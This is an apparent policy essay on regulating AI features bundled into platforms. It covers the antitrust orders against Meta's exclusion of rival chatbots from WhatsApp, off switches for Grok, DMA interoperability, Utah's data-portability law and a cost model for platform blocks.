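Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through an interface that Meta provides. Until January 2026, this interface let people chat on WhatsApp with ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would ban companies whose main product was an AI assistant from the interface. Other businesses could still use AI for supporting tasks such as customer service (SCL, *European Commission opens antitrust investigation into Meta’s new policy*, 2025).

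| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 15 October 2025 | Meta introduces the ban, with effect for existing chatbots from 15 January |
| 4 December 2025 | The Commission opens its case, which at first leaves out Italy |
| 22 December 2025 | AGCM orders Meta to suspend the ban in Italy |
| 12 January 2026 | Brazil's competition authority, CADE, does the same |
| 4 March 2026 | CADE's tribunal upholds its order; Meta lets rivals back in Europe for a fee |
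| 9 June 2026 | The Commission orders free access |
| August 2026 | Meta appeals to the EU's General Court |

Brazilians depend on WhatsApp even more than Italians do. PPC Land's *Brazil blocks Meta's WhatsApp AI chatbot ban in surprise move* (2026) reports that 99% of the country's smartphone owners have it installed. Meta argued that chatbots could overload its systems and that their developers did not need WhatsApp to compete. After losing, Meta charged developers $0.0625 per message, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil*. For a user who received 20 replies a day, a developer would owe Meta $37.50 a month, more than many people pay for an AI subscription.

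Meta said that CADE had prohibited it from excluding chatbots but not from charging them. In April CADE rejected this argument and upheld a daily fine of 250,000 reais until Meta complied in full. It reasoned that a company can shut someone out with a price as effectively as with a ban. This reasoning is useful for any order about a bundled feature. The measure is still temporary, as Baptista's *Analysis of the WhatsApp case before CADE* (2026) noted in July, and does not settle whether Meta broke Brazilian law.

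The Commission also concluded that Meta's fee had the same effect as a ban. Meta offered one free month in May, but the Commission went ahead with the order (Hancock, 2026, *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*). It gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that applied before 15 October (European Commission, 2026, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*). In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, Ribera (2026) said the order would last until the investigation ended, or June 2029 at the latest.

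Meta complained that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free, while ordinary European businesses paid for it (Chan 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta has a point about OpenAI, which could afford a reasonable fee. The argument is weaker for small developers, who would have to pay Meta for each message while competing with an assistant that Meta puts in front of the same users.

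#### Does a rival need WhatsApp?

A company normally has no duty to share its facilities with competitors. Under *Bronner* (1998), a case about newspaper delivery in Austria, a refusal is an abuse only if rivals cannot do business without access. According to a legal analysis summarised by PYMNTS, the Meta case will probably depend on this question. Meta has a decent argument that rivals can do business without access, since anyone can download ChatGPT's own app.

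That answer may not be enough, because in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that access need not be indispensable if the company built its platform for others to use as well. The case concerned Google's refusal to let an app for finding charging stations work with Android Auto, its software for cars. The Commission's description of WhatsApp's interface as "developed for and previously open to third parties" closely follows that ruling.

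The Commission published the full decision on 20 October. *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* (MLex) reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them. Meta's appeal and the main investigation are still open.

The Commission took about six months to issue this order, and Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures* reports that a complainant called it slower than Italy and Brazil. The Commission's Grok case has been open for more than ten months without an interim measure. It has therefore moved faster to protect rival chatbots from Meta than to protect people from an image editor, although it has similar powers to act urgently in both cases.

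If Meta fully complies with the Commission, WhatsApp users will be able to choose ChatGPT, but they will still see the Meta AI icon. An off switch for Meta AI would help people who want no assistant, but it would not help competitors such as Luzia.

### The Digital Markets Act was written for other products

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets duties for "gatekeepers", large companies whose platforms many businesses rely on to reach consumers. The European Commission can enforce these duties without proving dominance and harm in each case. Meta is a gatekeeper for WhatsApp, but three of the Act's most promising rules fit Meta AI badly.

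| Rule | What a gatekeeper must do | Fit with Meta AI in WhatsApp |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 5(8) | Not make people sign up for another of its main platform services in order to use a listed one | Poor: people can use WhatsApp without signing up for Meta AI |
| Article 6(3) | Let users uninstall apps from its operating system, and change defaults on its operating system, browser or virtual assistant | Poor: WhatsApp is none of these |
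| Article 6(7) | Give rivals free access to features that its operating system or virtual assistant controls | Poor: this would suit an assistant built into a phone |

Articles 6(3) and 6(7) also apply only to products the Commission has listed. In 2023 it listed WhatsApp as a messaging service but listed no virtual assistants. It could try to list Meta AI as a virtual assistant, which the Act defines as software that responds to requests and gives access to other services or controls devices. An assistant that books a taxi or orders dinner fits this definition well, but one that only answers questions fits awkwardly. Listing Meta AI would subject its own defaults and features to the Act, but would not clearly give anyone the right to delete its icon from WhatsApp.

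Macfarlanes' *AI tools under the antitrust spotlight* calls the DMA a "static rulebook" that seems ill-equipped for AI markets. The criticism is fair for bundled assistants. Lawmakers had phone apps and computer browsers in mind and did not plan for an assistant inside a chat window. The DMA requires WhatsApp to exchange messages with rival apps, but that requirement concerns conversations between people.

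Neither set of rules on tying is likely to separate Grok from X. X competes with Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, so an authority would struggle to prove that it is dominant. The Commission decided in October 2024 that X was not an important enough gateway for businesses to count as a gatekeeper. An authority that wanted an off switch for Grok would have to use safety or data protection law instead. X is large enough to fall under the EU's heaviest safety duties, so the authority could, for example, seek the switch as a way to reduce risk under Article 35 of the Digital Services Act.

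### An off switch protects the person who uses it

Suppose X gives every user a switch that removes Grok. A woman who uses it loses the edit button, but a colleague who keeps Grok can still edit a photograph of her so that she appears undressed. The switch doesn't protect her from this because it only controls her own use of Grok.

Turning the feature off by default would help her a little, because her colleague would have to find the setting first, and some people who misuse an editor on impulse would not bother. X could also let her stop Grok from editing anything she posts. That setting would be better, but it would not cover photographs of her that other people post.

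AGCM's decision quotes Meta's assurance that it does not train its AI on private WhatsApp messages unless someone in the chat shares them with the AI. One member of a family group can therefore make the others' messages available for training. In April 2025 WhatsApp introduced a setting called Advanced Chat Privacy, which stops everyone in a chat from using its messages for AI features. People can still copy a message by hand, but because the setting covers the whole chat, it protects them from one another's choices, which an individual setting could not do.

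Letting users choose between assistants could make image abuse worse. If X offered Grok alongside the rival systems that refused Reuters' test requests, someone who wanted a fake nude would pick whichever tool would make it. The people in the photographs would have only as much protection as the least careful company provided.

An authority that opens a platform to AI tools should therefore let the owner exclude any that fail a safety test. The Android Auto ruling allows a company to refuse access that would compromise the security or integrity of its platform. But Meta has an interest in finding its rivals unsafe, so an independent tester should apply the same test to every assistant, including Meta's own.

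### Where separation does help

Separation works much better when the person at risk is also the person using the service.

| Remedy | Unwanted exposure and data use | Children's use | Photographs of other people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off switch | Helps those who find it | Helps little if the child controls it | No protection |
| Off by default | Helps everyone who does not ask for the AI | Helps if only an adult can turn it on | Deters some casual abuse |
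| Choice of assistants | May only move the data to another company | No protection by itself | May increase abuse |
| Separate app | Helps everyone who does not install it | Helps if app stores or parents restrict it | Adds a step, and makes the tool easier to block |

AGCM found it unclear what Meta did with people's questions to Meta AI. A notice in the first chat stated that Meta did not use them to improve the AI, but other pages stated that Meta trained on interactions and led to a form for objecting to that use. Users can hardly be expected to sort this out, but someone who never opens the assistant gives Meta no such questions to use. Article 5(2) of the DMA also helps, because it prohibits a gatekeeper from combining personal data from WhatsApp with data from its other services without consent. That rule covers Meta AI whether or not the Commission lists it.

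For children, the default setting matters more than the option to turn the AI off, because a fourteen-year-old who is curious about a chatbot like Snap's will not turn it off to protect herself. A platform could leave the AI off for users under 18 unless a parent turned it on, but this works only if the platform knows which users are under 18. It also would not stop students from using a different app to make fake nude images of a classmate.

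Moving the AI feature to a separate app would also burden lawful users. A blind person who relies on an assistant inside a messaging app to describe friends' pictures would have to copy each one across. Turning the feature off by default would be a much smaller burden, because that person would only have to turn it on once in the settings.

### Building a feature that can come off

Separation could also make a later feature-level order much easier to carry out. If Tern, the imaginary messaging app, has built its Retouch editor into every part of its software, its engineers may need weeks to remove it, and internet providers can block it only by blocking Tern. A regulator could avoid this by setting some conditions before launch:

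- Retouch must have its own switch for each country and each surface.
- Messages, calls and groups must keep working when it is off.
- It must run from its own server name, which Tern may not change to avoid an order.

A court could then have Retouch turned off within hours. If Tern refused, providers could block the editor's server name without blocking messages. Tern could break the last condition by moving Retouch to its main server, but it would be openly defying an order. The conditions would add little work for Tern if it planned for them from the start.

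A fully separate app would be even easier to block or remove from app stores, provided the platform did not use buttons to reconnect it to the service, as X and Grok have done.

In Britain, moving Grok entirely to grok.com would make it easier to block, but Ofcom would have much less power to act against it because the Online Safety Act has a gap in its coverage of standalone chatbots. The AI Office would not have this problem in the EU. Until British ministers use their new powers over chatbots, Ofcom would be better off with an editor that stays inside X and is easy to turn off.

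## Making it easier to leave: interoperability and data portability

Users' dependence on X protects it from being blocked, because a court will hesitate to cut millions of people off from their contacts over one image editor. If users could reach the same people from another service, a block would silence fewer of them, and a court could approve one more readily. X would also have more to lose, since people who moved during the block might not come back.

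Data portability means people can take a copy of their data, such as posts and contacts, to another service. Interoperability means users of one service can exchange messages or posts with users of another. Telephone customers in many countries have both, because they can keep their number when they change companies and still call people who stayed with the old one.

Data portability alone does little for someone who uses X to reach an audience. EU data protection law already lets a cartoonist download her X data, including a list of her followers. But the list identifies them by account number, so it doesn't show which of them use Bluesky. If she moves there, followers who don't use it won't see the cartoons she posts.

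### How WhatsApp connects to other apps

The EU's main interoperability rule is Article 7 of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which applies to Meta's WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta must let other messaging companies connect free of charge on request, and must publish a "reference offer" with the technical details and terms. According to BEREC, the body of EU telecoms regulators, the duty has applied to WhatsApp since 7 March 2024 and to Messenger since 6 September 2024. The duty expands in stages, which are listed in a Commission document published by the Council of the European Union.

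| Function | Duty on WhatsApp begins | First working connection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages and files between two people | March 2024 | November 2025 |
| Group chats | September 2025 | December 2026 |
| Voice and video calls | September 2027 | None yet |

WhatsApp group chats in Europe have only just opened to other apps. Stan (2026), in *WhatsApp users in Europe can now join group chats from another app*, reports that the only app supporting them so far is Balsio, a small service formerly called BirdyChat.

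If Anna uses Balsio and wants to write to Bruno on WhatsApp, the process works roughly like this:

1. Bruno turns on third-party chats in WhatsApp. They are optional, and he can turn them off again at any time.
2. Balsio confirms Anna's identity to WhatsApp with a signed digital token, because WhatsApp has no account for her.
3. Anna's phone encrypts the message so that only Bruno's phone can read it. Meta (2024) asks other companies to use the Signal protocol, the encryption method that WhatsApp itself uses, or to show that theirs is equally secure.
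4. The encrypted message travels to WhatsApp's server, which delivers it to Bruno. PPC Land's *BirdyChat opens to 50K waitlist with WhatsApp interoperability in Europe* explains that Anna's app can connect to that server directly or go through a proxy, an intermediate server.

Encryption protects messages in transit, but WhatsApp can't control what Balsio's app does once it has decrypted Bruno's reply. Meta's *Messaging Interoperability* (2025) therefore promises to maintain encryption and other privacy guarantees only "as far as possible". WhatsApp also learns that Anna and Bruno are in contact, even though it can't read their messages.

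The other connected service is Haiket, a voice-messaging app that transcribes speech as people talk. Other companies have expressed interest but have not connected. Signal and Threema, two apps known for strict privacy, have also stayed out, though their users might benefit most. Their developers said in 2024 that they would not connect, partly because the apps collect much less information about their users than WhatsApp does.

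The only public figure for take-up is the 50,000 people on BirdyChat's waiting list when it opened, some of whom may never have used the app. WhatsApp has tens of millions of users in Italy alone. The launch of two connected services is better evidence that two companies hoped for demand for interoperability than that the demand exists, though the Commission document treats it as confirmation.

### The EU leaves social networks out for now

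Article 7 of the DMA covers private messages, not public posts. When lawmakers passed the DMA, they told the Commission to consider extending the article to social networks. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU’s First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* explains that an extension would require Facebook and Instagram to let their users communicate with people on other networks.

In its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), the European Commission decided in April that it was too early to extend the interoperability rules to social networks, because an outside study had found limited demand and greater technical difficulties than for messaging, and because the messaging rules had not applied for long enough to judge. MLex's *Social media platform interoperability not a priority for users, EU study says* (2026) reports that the study also identified a risk of strengthening companies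 that are already dominant. That could happen because small networks gain users partly from people who install a second app to reach particular friends. If those people could reach everyone from Instagram, many would not install the second app.

EFF's *European Commission Chooses to Keep EU Users Locked Up* (2026) criticises the decision, arguing that interoperability would let people move to a network with better privacy and still interact with friends who stayed behind. EFF is right that this would be valuable, and people rarely demand something they have never been able to try. But WhatsApp's experience gives the Commission little reason to expect a surge in demand.

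An extension would have covered TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn, but not X, which is not a gatekeeper. The European Commission's *DMA Review* says the Commission will keep monitoring demand, and the law requires another review within three years.

The think tank FOTI proposes opening social networks to third-party functions as well as to rival networks. Under such a rule, another company could offer an app that displayed X's posts without any Grok buttons. Its users could stay on X without seeing those buttons, although other people could still use Grok to edit their photographs.

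### Utah's law and the bills in Congress

Utah has gone further than the EU. The Utah Legislature's *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025) took effect on 1 July 2026 and applies to social networks of any size. Companies must give users, on request, a portable copy of their data, including their "social graph" (their connections, posts and interactions). They must also build an interface, using a free public standard, that lets users share that data with other networks and show their new posts to outsiders.

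The state's consumer protection division can fine a company up to $2,500 for each violation, but the Act doesn't specify how to count violations. If Utah counted one for each affected user, fines could reach $250 million for 100,000 users, but a single fine for a missing interface would be trivial. The division also has to enforce the Act within its existing budget. The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, told Deseret News (2025) that the later start date would give developers time to update their platforms and suggest changes to lawmakers.

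Those changes came before the Act took effect. The Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026), which apply from July 2027, require a company to get people's consent before transferring their data as part of someone else's social graph. This protects a woman who doesn't want a former partner to take her comments to another network, but it also makes the social graph less complete, because many people will ignore the request. The Legislature also considered a version of the bill that would have repealed the Act.

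The amendments also state that no company has to receive data, which greatly limits what Utah's Act can do for someone leaving X. A cartoonist in Salt Lake City can have X share her posts with Bluesky while she stays on X. If she moves to Bluesky, X doesn't have to show her new cartoons to the followers she left behind, though she needs that connection more than the first.

Nobody appears to have challenged the Act in court yet. A challenge would not be surprising, since NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, has sued over Utah's restrictions on children's use of social media. The objections are already familiar from Virginia, where the Consumer Choice Center's *CCC Raises Privacy and Free Speech Concerns Over Virginia SB 85* (2026) attacked a similar bill as an expansion of state power over product design. VPAP's *Consumer Data Protection Act* (2026) records that the state Senate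 passed that bill 40 to 0 in February, but it died in March.

A federal law could require interoperability and data portability nationwide. Senator Mark Warner first introduced the ACCESS Act in 2019 and reintroduced it most recently in May 2025, with one Republican and one Democratic co-sponsor. BillTrack50's *ACCESS Act of 2025* (2025) puts the threshold for coverage at 100 million monthly users. Covered companies would have to make data portable, connect with other platforms, and let users appoint an outside service to manage their privacy and account settings, according to *As Big Tech Fights Antitrust Enforcement in the Courts* (2025), from Warner's office. Such a service could turn off unwanted AI features for people who wouldn't find the setting themselves. The bill was still in committee in March 2026.

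### Networks that already connect

Some social networks interoperate even though no law requires them to, because they use an open protocol, a public standard that anyone can build on. The two main protocols differ in how they handle a user's move from one service to another.

ActivityPub connects Mastodon, a network of thousands of independently run servers, with other services, including parts of Meta's Threads. When someone posts, their server sends copies to the servers of their followers. A user who moves to another Mastodon server can bring followers along automatically, but not old posts. The old server has to announce the move, so the follower transfer fails if that server has already shut down.

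The AT Protocol, which Bluesky uses, separates a person's identity from the company that hosts their account. Someone who has kept a backup and a recovery key can move to a new host without the old host's help and keep their posts and followers. But few people prepare for this, and most accounts are still on Bluesky's own servers, so a block on those servers would affect most of the network.

X uses neither protocol, so people who leave it have to find their contacts again one by one. Volunteers have built tools that search Bluesky for the people someone follows on X, but the tools can find only people who have already joined Bluesky.

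### How many people move, and how many stay

Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 sent many users to Mastodon, whose monthly active users rose from fewer than 500,000 to about 2.5 million by early December. Within two months, that number fell by close to half, to about 1.4 million, still well above the level before the purchase.

The computer scientist Jiahui He and colleagues studied about 136,000 people who joined Mastodon in that period, and their findings help explain the decline. On average, only about 6% of the accounts each person had followed on Twitter moved too. Unsurprisingly, with most of their friends still on Twitter, many of them kept using both networks.

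Brazil's suspension of X in 2024 is a better test, because people there could not simply stay. Bluesky gained about 2.6 million users in the first week and said 85% of them, or about 2.2 million, were Brazilian. X had roughly 22 million users in Brazil, so about one person joined Bluesky for every ten who lost X. Others went to Threads, used a VPN or waited. Bluesky's daily activity fell later in September but stayed above its August level. It is much less clear how many of the new Brazilian users stayed after X returned in October.

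Bluesky grew again after the American election that November, but by mid-2025 the number of people posting each day had fallen by about half from its peak. In each of these cases, a shock led a minority of users to switch quickly, and only some of them stayed on the new platform. None of the people who left X or Twitter could bring their followers with them, so these cases show how hard it is to leave without interoperability, but not how many people would leave if they had it.

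### Objections to opening the platforms

Connecting services gives spammers more ways to reach people. WhatsApp detects spam partly from how an account behaves and how its phone connects, and it gets less of this information when messages arrive through another company's proxy. A partner that checks new accounts carelessly could become a source of fraud for everyone else. The optional design reduces the risk, since Bruno receives nothing from outside apps unless he turns them on, and he can choose who may add him to mixed groups. Article 7 also lets Meta take necessary and proportionate steps to protect security. The Commission needs to examine those steps closely, because Meta could also cite security to keep rivals out.

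Harmful images can also cross between services. If X and Mastodon were connected, a fake nude posted on X would reach Mastodon servers within seconds. X could delete its own copy and ask the other servers to do the same, but a badly run server might ignore the request. Each connected service would therefore have to check incoming images itself, which a small volunteer-run server may not be able to do. Interoperability rules should let a service refuse images from a network that fails an independent safety test while still accepting its text. Article 7's exceptions for integrity, security and privacy probably don't allow this.

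Interoperability can also expose people to AI features in apps they don't use. If a WhatsApp user who avoids Meta AI sends a voice message to a friend who listens to it in an app like Haiket, that app may transcribe it. Her own settings can't prevent this, so the connected app should at least tell her before she sends anything.

The slow start is a stronger objection. WhatsApp's first connection took 20 months after the duty began, but a regulator dealing with an image editor needs a remedy within days. Interoperability is useless as an emergency measure unless lawmakers have required it years earlier. A company with 50,000 people on its waiting list also cannot suddenly take in a country's WhatsApp users. A larger service would have to be ready to do so, and most of them have declined to connect.

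However, low take-up before a crisis is a poor measure of the value of having third-party chats as an option. Someone who never uses them in normal times might turn to them at once during a block, much as demand for VPNs jumped in Nepal. But people have to know that the option exists, and the other app has to work.

Public audiences are the hardest to move to another network because, for example, a newspaper's readers can't agree to leave together. Interoperability would solve this only if the old network had to keep delivering posts from people who left, which Utah's law does not require.

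### What a connection can do during a block

If a government blocked WhatsApp, interoperability could restore contact with WhatsApp users abroad. A mother in Nepal, for example, could switch to Balsio, if it operated there, and keep writing to a son in Qatar who used WhatsApp. She still couldn't reach people in Nepal who had only WhatsApp, because their phones couldn't connect to its servers.

Even that depends on the technical design. If her Balsio app connected directly to WhatsApp's servers, the block would probably cut it off too. If her messages went through a Balsio server abroad, her internet provider would see only a connection to Balsio. An authority that wants people to have a substitute should therefore favour the proxy, even though it makes spam harder to detect, and avoid blocking traffic between the companies' servers.

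A block on X would work in a similar way if X were connected to Bluesky. People in the country could no longer open X's version of Grok, but they could still read posts from X on Bluesky, including any fake nudes that Bluesky failed to catch. The block would do little for a woman whose picture was already circulating, but it would preserve far more lawful speech than a block without that connection.

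Users have to be able to move their data before a platform is blocked, because once internet providers cut off x.com, they can't log in to download it or announce where they have moved. A court could give users two weeks' notice and order X to keep its export tools working until the block starts, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

### A model of what a block costs

A simple formula shows why substitutes matter:

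**Cost of a block = users affected × share with no substitute × days**

The result is measured in person-days without a usable way to communicate. In a hypothetical country with five million X users, an image editor would make 2,000 fake nudes a day. A seven-day block would prevent 14,000 images if it stopped all of them.

| Share with no substitute | Cost in person-days | Person-days lost per image prevented |
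| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 28 million | 2,000 |
| 50% | 17.5 million | 1,250 |
| 20% | 7 million | 500 |

Cutting the share from 80% to 20% reduces the cost by three-quarters, so a court that would accept seven days at 80% could, on cost alone, accept 28 days at 20%.

Shortening the block reduces the total harm but not the harm per image prevented. A one-day block at 80% results in only 4 million lost person-days, but it also prevents only 2,000 images, so the loss is still 2,000 person-days per image. Better substitutes reduce the loss per image, which makes each day of the block easier to justify.

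It is hard to measure how many users have no substitute for a platform. Brazil's figures don't show that 90% of X's users there had none, because some who never joined Bluesky could phone their friends. Some who did join still had no real substitute. A journalist whose new account has no readers, for example, has lost nearly as much as one who never joined. Before asking for a block, a regulator should ask a sample of users whom they reach on X and how else they could reach them.

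The people left without a substitute probably differ from other users. They may be older, have less technical skill or belong to a small community that gathers only on X. A court should consider who they are as well as how many there are, because losing X could hurt them much more than it would hurt the average user.

Even a very low share would not justify a block while milder measures were still available. Better substitutes would matter most after X had refused every milder measure, because the main argument against a block would then be the loss of lawful speech.
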